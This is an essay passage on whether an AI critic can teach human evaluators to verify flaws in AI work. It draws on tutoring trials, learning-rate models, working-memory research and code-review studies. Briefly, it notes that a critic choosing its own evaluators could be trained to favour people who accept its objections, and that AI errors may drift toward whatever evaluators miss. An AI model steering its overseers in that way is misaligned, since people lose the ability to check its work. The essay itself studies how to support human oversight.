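Students could also tell the tutor what confuses them, but they seldom do. Hazlett saw the chance to ask questions as one of the strengths of explanation, yet in 28 hours of typed tutoring for an important physiology course, medical students asked only about 3.3 substantial questions an hour. Tutors often ask "Do you understand?", but weak students tend to say yes whether or not they understand.

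Schoolteachers are good at judging which students are doing well. Engelen, Camp and colleagues (2018), in *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, cite a review of 75 studies that found a correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and students' measured achievement. They then tested whether teachers also know which material a student has understood. In their first experiment, 255 Dutch children aged about 12 read six short texts and answered five questions on each. Their 14 teachers, who had taught them for an average of nine months, predicted how well each child had learned each text. The correlation between predictions and results across each child's six texts was −0.02, no better than guessing.

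Some teachers also saw keywords or a summary that the child had written about each text, but this did not make their predictions more accurate. In a second experiment, teachers judged the children's written work without seeing the children's names, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.06 with the test scores. The tests were short and unreliable, so even a perfect judge of comprehension could not have predicted the scores very well. Still, a result so close to zero suggests that teachers know far more about which children are strong than about what a given child has understood. A critic would need to know what an official has understood, because a generally capable official may still have missed a particular idea.

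An AI critic need not have all the same weaknesses. It can quiz an evaluator as often as necessary and adjust the lesson to each answer. *StudentBench* (2026) gave both AI and human tutors a list of the mistakes each student had made on an earlier test, but did not show them the final test questions. Students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, gained about as much from AI tutoring as from human tutoring. So AI tutors can match human tutors when both know what the student got wrong, and a critic could find out what an evaluator gets wrong by giving a short quiz.

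### Trials of AI tutors

Experiments in schools and universities have produced very different results. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Google's Gemini model in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students in those classes worked in pairs on questions their teachers had prepared. Gemini mostly responded with guiding questions and gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages.

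The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 SD more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Each hour of use added about 0.016 SD. Stronger students gained more, and the reported trend implies that a student one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and administered the tests. The teachers also planned the lessons and led discussions, so Gemini may not account for the whole gain.

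In Tennessee, an AI tutor seemed to add little to online mathematics practice. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year more than students who received the usual extra lessons. Earlier estimates suggest that the same practice without an AI tutor would have helped about as much.

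Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, even though help was one click away. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

In a university trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which instructors got an AI assistant for their courses (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). When sections of the same course could be compared, students with access to the assistant ended the term with grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Their recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback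 on a student's own work.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If all the harm came from using it, users would have lost about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), which is hard to believe. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of giving them. Having an assistant may have changed a course in other ways, but the trial provides little evidence about the effects of AI tutoring itself.

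*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that AI help can do harm. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some used only their books and notes, some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. They had relied on the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The hints largely prevented this harm, but students who received them did no better than those who had practised without AI.

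Restrictions on AI tutoring do not always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good scores. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read alone first. One possible reason for the difference from the Turkish study is that students there could finish their practice problems by copying answers, whereas copying would not have helped the university students prepare.

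Careful design by teachers may matter too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD on tests that students typically took on paper under supervision. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, so the effect could be small or large.

### One idea in one sitting

An AI critic needs to teach an evaluator to use one idea well enough to tell real flaws from false ones, preferably before she gives her verdict that day. It does not need to raise her average score across a course. An average gain that would count as a success in a school may still leave most evaluators unable to tell which flaws are real.

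Suppose that 10% of officials would pass a transfer test on selection effects without any teaching. If their scores follow a bell curve and a lesson raises everyone's score by the same amount, the share who pass would change as follows:

| Gain from the lesson | Where a gain of this size was found | Officials who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% |
| 0.26 SD | Gemini in Sierra Leone | 15% |
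| 0.37 SD | Average in the 2020 review of tutoring | 18% |
| 0.84 SD | Tutoring, on narrow tests | 33% |
| 2 SD | Anania and Burke | 76% |

A short lesson on one idea should have a larger effect than the average for a whole course. A student can learn one topic thoroughly and barely improve their score on a broad test that covers dozens of others. The narrow-test figure of 0.84 SD is therefore a fairer guide to what a critic might achieve than 0.27 SD. Anania and Burke taught probability to children who had never studied it, which is close to what the official needs, though they had three weeks.

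Evaluators may also be better motivated than the students in Tennessee. As Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, the technology is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but most students do not use it that way. A developer pays its evaluators and can make the lesson part of the job. That should improve attendance, but an official with 40 reports to read may still rush through the lesson.

Some experiments have tested single lessons. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 trial at Harvard in which students in a physics course learned roughly twice as much from an AI tutor built for the course as from a well-designed class, based on a test taken straight afterwards. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in one supervised session. Those with access to AI scored 0.27 SD higher on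 a test taken without it, and the gain persisted a week later. Access to AI made little difference to the quality of their essays, which the researchers used to measure higher-order skills.

In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) also tested lessons on single topics, with 274 people studying algebra or statistics. Only the group with help written by ChatGPT learned significantly more than the group without help. The difference between ChatGPT's help and human tutors' help was not significant, so the study is weak evidence that the model explained better, but reasonable evidence that a model can write useful help for familiar school topics. Ideas that few people have taught may be harder for a model to explain.

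Narrow tests can also make a lesson look more effective than it is. If the same people write the lesson and the test, learners can score well by recognising the lesson's wording and examples. The 0.84 SD figure measures how well tutored students did on the material they had studied, so it doesn't show how well they would do on a transfer test.

A developer could decide whose verdicts to keep by using the method of Bloom's students, who quizzed learners, corrected them and quizzed them again. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried a similar rule with more than 6,000 middle-school students during one mathematics class. Some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and some had an AI tutor.

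The rule raised the share of students who got three right in a row by 28.7 percentage points in the first exercise, but by itself it produced no clear gain on a test a week later. Among students under the rule, those with the AI tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, they scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on a question from that exercise, though the difference was only marginally significant. Forgetting matters less for an evaluator who gives her verdict the same afternoon. But some of those students may have got three right in a row by repeating a procedure they had just seen. An evaluator who did the same could pass the quiz and still misjudge the report.

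## Learning speed and inferential distance

The official at the research funder lacks one idea, but someone evaluating a technical proof may lack ten, and may be unable to follow the last until she has learned the other nine. The second premise of the argument for teaching critics is that she can learn them in time. Whether she can depends on how many ideas she lacks and how much practice each one takes.

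### Counting the missing ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, uses "inferential distance" to mean the gap between what a listener knows and what they need to know to follow a claim. His essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) argues that people underestimate this gap. A hunter-gatherer who finds an oasis only has to say where it is, because everyone in the band knows what an oasis is. Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to expect all explanations to be that short. The evolutionary story is speculative, but the mistake is familiar. A biologist may defend evolution as the simplest explanation, which may persuade a physicist but not someone who never learned why scientists value simplicity. In Yudkowsky's experience, explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. Listeners tend to think a speaker is a fool if they see no support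 for the claim, so an evaluator might dismiss a critic's correct objection.

An evaluator's inferential distance from an objection is the number of ideas she has to learn before she can follow it. To count them, we can draw the ideas behind the objection as a graph, with an arrow from each idea to every idea that depends on it, and mark the ones she lacks.

The official lacks only the idea that selection can create a correlation, so her distance is one. A critic that used the statistician's phrase "conditions on a collider" would also have to teach her what a causal diagram is, what a collider is and what conditioning means, which makes the distance four. The flaw is the same, so a critic should look for the shortest route to it. (If the critic cannot put an idea into human terms at all, no route through that idea will help.)

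Education researchers routinely divide what students learn into units called knowledge components, though where one ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement. They identify each component by a set of tasks that require it. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025) started from a list of about 250 components for a first college chemistry course, such as converting between mass and moles.

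### How much practice one idea takes

Ken Koedinger and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to study what fast learners did differently, but they could not find any, according to The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*. Their 2023 analysis covered 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, in 27 datasets from educational software. The learners ranged from elementary school to college, and the subjects included mathematics, science and languages.

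The researchers measured progress in log odds, because a percentage point is worth more near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% correct removes a fifth of a student's errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten-elevenths of them. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

| Correct answers | Odds | Log odds |
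|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 65% | 1.9 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Learners usually approach 100% along a flattening curve. As MAA's *The mathematics of growth mindset* explains, taking the logarithm turns that curve into a straight line. Koedinger's team fitted such lines with this model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

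T is the number of times student i has already practised idea k. The first bracket is the starting point, made up of an average (θ), an adjustment for the student (θᵢ) and one for the idea (βₖ). The second bracket is the gain per attempt, made up in the same way.

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, summarise the results. After a lesson or some reading, the typical student got about 65% of first attempts right. Each attempt then added about 0.09 log odds, and the student needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 8.5 attempts. The difference probably comes from taking medians across 27 sets of data.)

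Students differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. Those a quarter of the way up the range of starting points needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, and those three-quarters of the way up needed about four. For students at the same two points in the range of learning speeds, the figures were eight and seven. Learning speed varied more between ideas than between students. In the chemistry course, students gained 0.11 log odds per attempt at predicting differences in melting points, but only 0.036 at calculating changes in vapour pressure.

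The software created good conditions for learning. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* mentions its active practice and immediate feedback, and some programs also gave hints and worked examples. Koedinger told the Hechinger Report that learning speeds probably vary more when students work on paper without that help.

### Replications and doubts

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (2024), repeated the analysis with more than 15,000 students on six mathematics topics. They work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the software those students used. They also found that students improved at similar speeds, but the average gain ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 log odds per attempt, about two to five times the original figure. They warn that the model is new and that it estimated some average starting points poorly.

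AI-written exercises have not made practice more efficient so far. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) studied 7,161 users of their own company's app, which uses language models to divide a student's course material into ideas and write exercises on each. Users gained 0.066 log odds per attempt and typically needed 7.22 attempts to reach 80%. The comparison with the 2023 results is rough because the people and the material differed, but it gives no reason to expect that a critic could reduce the number of attempts just by writing the exercises itself.

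Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, argues that the 2023 analysis hides differences between learners. One student understands a lesson at once, starts practice at 75% accuracy and needs three or four attempts to reach 80%. Another half-understands it, starts at 55% and needs 13. Most people would say the first student learned faster, yet the model gives both a rate of just under 0.1 log odds per attempt, because it counts whatever they learned from the lesson as part of their starting point. This good objection matters for critics because their explanations serve as the lesson. The 2023 figures show how much practice people need after an explanation, but not how much they learned from it.

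Lee and colleagues found a problem with the estimated learning rates when they refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at each idea where the data allowed it. The estimated spread in students' learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in their starting points hardly changed. The typical gain per attempt rose from 0.088 to 0.126 log odds.

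Lee and colleagues then separated short runs of practice from runs of more than ten attempts in the nine data sets that allowed it. Gains were smaller in the long runs in all nine, and in four of the data sets students gained at most 0.013 log odds per attempt in those runs. Practice may bring less improvement as it goes on. The long runs may also contain more struggling students, because many programs let students move on once they have mastered an idea. Lee and colleagues conclude that the evidence for similar learning speeds depends on which attempts researchers count, not that students learn at very different speeds.

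### A time budget

Suppose a flaw rests on ten ideas, all new to the evaluator, and she has a 0.8 probability of grasping each one, the level Koedinger's team treated as mastery of an idea. If the ten are independent, her probability of grasping all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so she would be unable to confirm the flaw about nine times out of ten.

She needs about a 99% chance of grasping each idea to have a 90% chance of grasping all ten, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Going from 65% to 99% requires a gain of about 4 in log odds. At 0.09 per attempt, that takes roughly 44 attempts per idea, or 440 in all.

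Waechter, Reading and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation*, give a rough idea of how long an attempt takes an adult. They followed 314 medical students who were learning to recognise 14 heart rhythms from short printed traces. The researchers estimated that an average student needed 34 practice cases and 112 minutes to score 75% on an exam, or about 3.3 minutes per case. At that pace, the cost of a 90% chance of grasping everything would be:

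| Missing ideas | Level needed on each | Attempts per idea | Attempts in all | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18 | 18 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 96.5% | 30 | 90 | 5 hours |
| 5 | 97.9% | 36 | 180 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 99% | 44 | 440 | 24 hours |

The total practice an evaluator needs grows faster than the number of new ideas, because each extra idea also raises how well she must know all the others. Koedinger and colleagues estimate that chemistry students with weaker mathematics made about 1,300 practice attempts in a semester, and those with stronger mathematics about 1,570. Confirming one flaw that rests on ten new ideas would take about a third as much practice.

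This calculation extrapolates from school data, and several of its assumptions could be wrong:

- **Independence:** People who grasp one idea are probably more likely to grasp the next. If the same people always succeeded and the same people always failed, 80% on each idea would mean 80% on all ten, and the extra practice would be unnecessary.
- **Correct answers as understanding:** People who understand an idea still slip, and people who don't can guess. An evaluator might grasp an idea well enough for a verdict without getting 99% of exercises right.
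- **The starting point:** The budget assumes that the critic's explanation alone gets her to 65%.
- **A constant rate:** With the lowest and highest rates that Simpson and colleagues found, the 440 attempts become about 250 or 80. With the 0.126 from students' first ten attempts, they become about 310. But if learning slows down as much as it did in some of the long runs, she might never reach 99%.

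Adults who learn to read medical images seem to reach a ceiling. The curve that Waechter and colleagues fitted to their students' scores levels off at 88%. In *Prostate MRI learning curves* (Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues, 2025), 14 trainee doctors judged 200 scans and got feedback on each. They stopped improving after about 70 to 75 scans, and at the end they agreed with the experts' verdict on 77% to 81% of scans. The experts had initially disagreed on 19% of the scans, so unclear cases probably account for some of that ceiling. These scores are for whole tasks, not single ideas, but if an evaluator could never get beyond 88% on each of ten independent ideas, she would grasp all ten only about 28% of the time, however long she practised.

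The figure of 440 is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. It is safer to conclude that teaching one missing idea could fit into an afternoon, while teaching ten could easily take days. A developer can try to reduce this time by choosing evaluators who need less teaching, teaching each of them less, or sharing the work among several people.

### Choosing the nearest evaluator

An evaluator who knows seven of the ten ideas needs about 90 attempts instead of 440. Partial knowledge of all ten helps much less. Someone who starts at 75% on each idea reaches 80% with far less practice than someone who starts at 55%, but still needs about 38 attempts per idea to reach 99%, compared with 48 for the person who starts at 55%. So a developer should look for people who have mastered most of the ideas, even if the rest are completely new to them.

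Relevant expertise can make a large difference. In *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, four experienced readers of X-rays got 73% of cases right, while seven medical students got 36%. The experienced readers also had harder cases and spent less time on each, 93 seconds compared with the students' 126.

Job titles and years of experience are a poor guide to who has that expertise. Stegarescu and colleagues compared radiology trainees, most of whom had spent years reading other kinds of scan, with urology trainees who had no imaging experience. The two groups became about equally accurate on the main task, and extra years in radiology made no significant difference. In *Improving Skin Cancer Diagnostics Through a Mobile App*, doctors' years of experience with skin problems did not predict their scores on a first test. Choosing evaluators with a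 short quiz on the ideas behind a flaw would probably work better than choosing them by their CVs.

To write that quiz, the developer has to know which ideas the flaw depends on, and the critic may be the only source for them. If the critic also chose the evaluators, training could favour picking people who accept its objections, whether or not they are the best judges. Specialists are also scarce and expensive, and they may share their field's blind spots. In frontier AI research, the people closest to understanding the flaw may work for the company that wants the work approved.

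### Teaching only what one verdict needs

A critic can also teach only the parts of a subject that affect the verdict. *Nurses’ learning curves for ultrasound assessment of gastric content* followed eight nurses who learned to use ultrasound only to judge what was in someone's stomach. They reached a 90% success rate after a median of 23 scans. *Emergency medicine residents’ learning curve in diagnosing deep vein thrombosis* estimates that junior doctors need 13 cases to reach 90% at finding clots in leg veins by ultrasound. That estimate comes from only four doctors, and only two clearly became proficient.

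Broader skills take longer to learn. In the skin cancer trial, family doctors who practised with an app raised their average test score from 52% to 66%. Even those who completed the planned 500 cases reached only about 70%. The comparison is loose because the tests differed in difficulty as well as breadth, but it is consistent with the time budget calculation.

The chemistry course better shows how a critic might do this. It taught students mathematics as each problem required it. Students with weak mathematics started with lower scores on problems that used it, but they learned chemistry as fast as the others. Koedinger and colleagues think this timely help probably strongly influenced learning rates. A critic could likewise explain a piece of algebra at the step that uses it, without first teaching an algebra course.

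An evaluator who has learned only part of a subject may not notice when a case falls outside that part. Suppose the official has learned that when a funder selects projects for either of two qualities, an analysis of only the funded projects is misleading. The funder now asks where to send its auditors. An AI system reports that half of the funded novel projects lack rigour, while all the other funded projects are rigorous, and recommends auditing the novel ones. The critic objects that the report covers only funded projects. The objection is wrong, because the funder can only audit projects it has funded, and among those the difference is real. But the official's lesson was about a different question, whether novelty harms rigour in general. Unless she also learned that the effect of selection depends on the question, she will probably accept the objection.

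### Teaching a group

A developer could write one course and use it for many evaluators, though each evaluator would still have to do her own practice. Waechter and colleagues used the same automated lessons at two medical schools. Their students completed 18,466 practice cases and emailed the instructors only 51 questions.

Her practice can also help her judge many reports. If she spends 24 hours learning ten ideas and then judges 100 reports that depend on them, the learning time averages about 15 minutes per report. This works for flaws that recur, such as selection effects. It works less well if training shifts an AI system's errors towards whatever evaluators still miss, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. Evaluators will also forget some of what they learn, and Waechter and colleagues did not test whether their students still had the skill months later.

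Pooling verdicts can reduce the practice each person needs. Suppose a developer teaches 20 people all ten ideas, but only until each person has an 80% chance of grasping any given idea. That takes about 85 attempts per person, or just under five hours. Each person then has an 11% chance of grasping all ten, so if their results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one does. The developer gets an answer in an afternoon instead of after 24 hours of practice, but the group makes about 1,700 attempts in total, compared with 440 for one well-taught evaluator.

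A majority vote would waste this advantage, because if the rest were wrong, they would outvote the one or two people who understood the flaw. The developer needs a good test of understanding to identify the people who understood it. The evaluators' mistakes may also be correlated, because all 20 learned from the same critic.

### Splitting a flaw among specialists

Ten people could instead learn one idea each, all at the same time. Each would need 44 attempts, or about two and a half hours. People who already know their parts would need hardly any teaching, if the developer can find them. Large scientific projects already work like this, since few of their members could check every part.

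In the funder's case, two people would be enough. A statistician can confirm that, if the funding decision depends on both novelty and rigour, the analysis is misleading. A grants officer can confirm that the decision depends on both. Neither needs to know what the other knows, and anyone can combine their answers.

But the statistician and the grants officer could each be right about their own part and still reach the wrong verdict. The statistician assumes that "rigour" means the same thing in the funding rule and in the report. Suppose the funder scored the rigour of each proposal, the report measured the rigour of the finished project, and the two are unrelated. Selection for the first would not explain a gap in the second, so the statistician's objection would fail. To notice this, someone has to combine the grants officer's knowledge of how the funder scored proposals with the statistician's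 knowledge of why that matters. After such a division, nobody on the team has both, so nobody understands the whole flaw. The critic could check whether the two answers fit together, but the team would then have to take its word for the step that decides the verdict.

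## How much of a technical critique one session can hold

If one evaluator learns every idea behind a flaw, nobody has to combine the answers of several specialists. But she has to keep those ideas in mind together while she judges the work, which is the third premise of the argument for teaching critics. Working memory is psychologists' term for the small store that holds ideas while a person uses them.

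George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), a review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, calls that figure a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan's evidence points to a limit of three to five chunks. A chunk can be any size, as long as the person has learned to treat its parts as one thing. Someone who knows the FBI and NASA can hold the letters F, B, I, N, A, S, A as two chunks instead of seven.

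BPS's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* explains Cowan's view that working memory consists of whatever ideas in long-term memory are most active at the moment. An expert can therefore recall a complicated idea as a single chunk, while someone who learned it ten minutes ago may have to hold its parts separately. Cowan notes that some researchers doubt whether people have a separate temporary store at all, but that dispute is about what causes the limit on working memory, and the limit affects an evaluator either way.

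### Counting the parts of the funder's flaw

Cognitive load theory applies this limit to teaching. *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* (Beege, Nebel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from thinking about what the learner needs to understand, from extraneous load, which comes from dealing with poor presentation. Load depends largely on element interactivity, the number of parts a learner has to consider together for any of them to make sense. Vocabulary has little of it because people can learn one word at a time, while grammar has a lot. A list of 50 spelling mistakes is therefore easy to take in despite its length, but a two-sentence critique may be hard if many of its parts only make sense together.

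To see why the report on novelty and rigour is wrong, the official has to connect six things:

1. The funder paid for any proposal that was novel or rigorous.
2. Every funded project that is not novel must therefore be rigorous.
3. A novel project got its money whether or not it was rigorous.
4. Proposals with neither quality are missing from the data.
5. The report compares funded novel projects with other funded projects.
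6. Its conclusion is about research in general.

If she loses hold of the sixth, she will make the same objection to the report on where to send auditors, which was right to cover only funded projects. A statistician knows the first four as one familiar pattern, so she has three things to hold: the pattern, the comparison and the conclusion. That puts the official above Cowan's limit and the statistician below it. (Another person could reasonably count five parts or eight, because nothing fixes where one element ends and the next begins.)

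The official can still follow the argument, because she doesn't have to keep all six points in mind from the start. Once she has worked out the second and third, she can combine them into "the rule creates a gap". The practice in the time budget also helps, since an idea she has used many times takes up one place in working memory instead of several. Jargon such as "conditions on a collider" makes the argument harder to follow, because she has to decode it while keeping everything else in mind. That load is extraneous if she only needs a verdict, but it would be intrinsic if she wanted to learn statistical vocabulary.

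### Lessons that are easier to hold

Researchers have tested several ways to fit more into a session. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that worked examples, which show a solution step by step, raised mathematics performance by an average of 0.48 SD across 55 studies. A critique is closer to a worked example with a mistake in it. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combined 42 papers on such examples and found that people learned more when someone explained the error, or prompted them to explain it, than when the error went unexplained.

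Segmenting means dividing a lesson into meaningful parts, usually with the learner deciding when to go on. *A meta-analysis of the segmenting effect* (Rey, Beege and colleagues, 2019) combined 56 investigations and found that segmenting reduced cognitive load and had small to medium benefits for both memory and transfer, but made lessons longer. A handbook chapter, *Principles for Managing Essential Processing in Multimedia Learning*, reports a median benefit of 0.79 SD from ten tests of segmenting and 0.75 SD from 16 tests of teaching people the names and features of the main concepts beforehand. The meta-analysis covers more studies and found a weaker effect of segmenting, so the chapter's figure for teaching terms first may also be too high.

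Help of this kind can hinder people who do not need it, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned better when each line came with a modern translation and notes, while experts did better with the original alone. The experts presumably had to read the notes, match them to what they already knew and discard them.

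A little expertise may be enough to produce the reversal. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned about statistical data analysis from a text and a computer program, with or without added explanations. The "experts" were students whose introductory text contained extra examples and illustrations. The reversal appeared on transfer questions but not on recall questions. So the first half of a critic's lesson could teach evaluators enough that the explanations in the second half get in their way.

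But the evidence is mixed. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes research on expertise reversal as contradictory. In *Rethinking pre-training*, a glossary and concept maps reduced extraneous load for all 136 students, including those who already knew more. Rey and colleagues found that segmenting improved memory more for knowledgeable learners than for beginners. A critic therefore has to find out which of the needed ideas an evaluator lacks, rather than just explain less to anyone with a doctorate. It could put the rest in a glossary she can ignore.

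### Length and tiredness in real checking work

Code review, in which programmers look for mistakes in one another's changes, provides the best evidence about people who are checking rather than studying. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, mostly professionals, to review one small and two large changes with planted bugs. They also tested the memory of 45 of them by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic.

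Reviewers' scores on the memory test correlated at 0.24 with how many bugs they found that required combining information from several places in the code, and at −0.01 with how many other bugs they found. Element interactivity would predict this difference, since a mistake visible in one line makes little demand on memory. The link is modest, though, and the time reviewers spent was a better predictor. Many people with excellent memories still missed the bugs that required combining information.

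Length had a clearer effect. One kind of bug, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order, appeared in both small and large changes. Reviewers found it in 76% of the small reviews, but only 9 of 25 reviewers (36%) found it when it was in the first large change.

Even within a short review, the last file may get less care than the first. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed a change of five short files containing two planted bugs. For one bug, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of the reviewers would find it when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last. Position made no difference for the other bug.

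In a much larger study, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 sets of changes on GitHub. Each additional file in a set lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to roughly 60% over ten more files. The link between a file's position and later bugs was weaker. Developers had to fix bugs in 56.7% of the files listed first and in 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Files with more comments were no less likely to need fixes, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how well someone has checked a file.

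A widely cited guideline from a study at Cisco limits code reviews to an hour and a few hundred lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines, and the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's adds that reviews became much less effective after about an hour. Smart Bear, which analysed the data, sells review software, and large changes may simply contain fewer bugs per line. Still, Baum and colleagues saw something similar in a single sitting. Their participants averaged 30 minutes and 3.7 bugs found on the first large review, then 21 minutes and 3.0 bugs on the second.

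Not every kind of judgement gets worse during a session. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people compared pairs of texts for signs of AI writing, and their choices were almost identical in the early, middle and late parts of the session. But those choices were never far from an even split, so there was little accuracy to lose. A quarter of the comparisons also took less than 11 seconds, whereas someone evaluating a technical critique may have to keep an argument in mind for an hour.

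### Reviewing long AI output

AI agents usually leave a record of their steps for people to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. The participants found the records long and repetitive, and missed small errors with large consequences. Only one of nine completed attempts was wrong when the task was to put a pizza in an online basket. Ten of twelve were wrong when the task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes, which depends on two children's ages, several prices and the number of visits. The agent may also have made more mistakes on the harder task, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewers alone.

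Shorter output isn't always easier to judge. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed 24 people explanations of 42 to 150 words written by a language model. People rejected about 54% of the wrong explanations of medium length, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. Only seven of the explanations were wrong, so each length was tested on a few questions that may have differed in other ways. The result is too weak to set an ideal length, but it doesn't support the idea that more explanation makes people better at catching errors. In the circuit trial, too, short expert explanations seemed to teach more than long generated ones.

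People also respond to overload by lowering their standards. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they put finishing ahead of understanding when they were short of time. Some checked only whether the output looked plausible or the program ran. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran generic checks, missed defects that caused no visible failure, and were confident anyway. An evaluator who can't hold a critique in mind may therefore check something easier instead of reporting that she is lost.

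### Whether load explains these results

The main weakness of the theory is that cognitive load is hard to measure. Baum and colleagues note that researchers usually rely on people's own rankings of mental load, and that cognitive load is less clearly defined than working memory. They didn't measure load themselves, but assumed that large changes caused more of it. If overload was why reviewers missed bugs in large changes, those with smaller working memories should have been affected most, but they found no significant sign of that. The reviewers may instead have worked faster or cared less.

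Questionnaires are not much better. Beege and colleagues used one that measures intrinsic load by asking people to rate statements such as "This task was very complex", and extraneous load by asking them to rate statements about finding the important information. A beginner can hardly know whether a text is confusing because the subject is difficult or because the author wrote it badly.

Their experiment also shows that load and learning can be only loosely connected. They gave 138 students a text about tsunamis, in either a clear or a barely legible font. Students who read the barely legible font reported more load, yet they learned just as much and judged their own learning more accurately. Highlighting the main points in colour did improve students' answers to transfer questions. Defenders of the theory can reply that some difficulty makes people think harder, but if extra load can harm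 learning, help it or do neither, the theory gives a developer little guidance in advance. *The influence of the order and congruency* makes a related criticism of expertise reversal, which is that its original formulation did not specify how expertise changes the effect of a teaching method.

A developer choosing between two versions of a critique should therefore compare evaluators' verdicts on new cases rather than ask which version felt easier. The limit on working memory is still a good reason to expect trouble when a critique has many new parts that depend on one another.

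### Cutting a critique into steps

An obvious remedy is for the critic to present one small step at a time and wait until the evaluator agrees. The results on segmenting support this for lessons. However, in *The Effects of Temporal Contiguity and Expertise on Acquisition of Tactical Movements*, novices remembered the movements better when they were presented in small steps than in large ones, but best when the different parts of the presentation came at the same time.

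The evidence is less favourable for checking. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) had 28 developers and students review the same code, either as one change or as two separate ones. Those who received it in two parts raised one false alarm, compared with six in the other group. They found 17 of a possible 42 planted bugs, against 20 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not understand the purpose of the code any better. The two parts were also separate jobs, a new feature and a tidying-up of old code, so splitting them did little harm, whereas the steps of an argument depend on one another.

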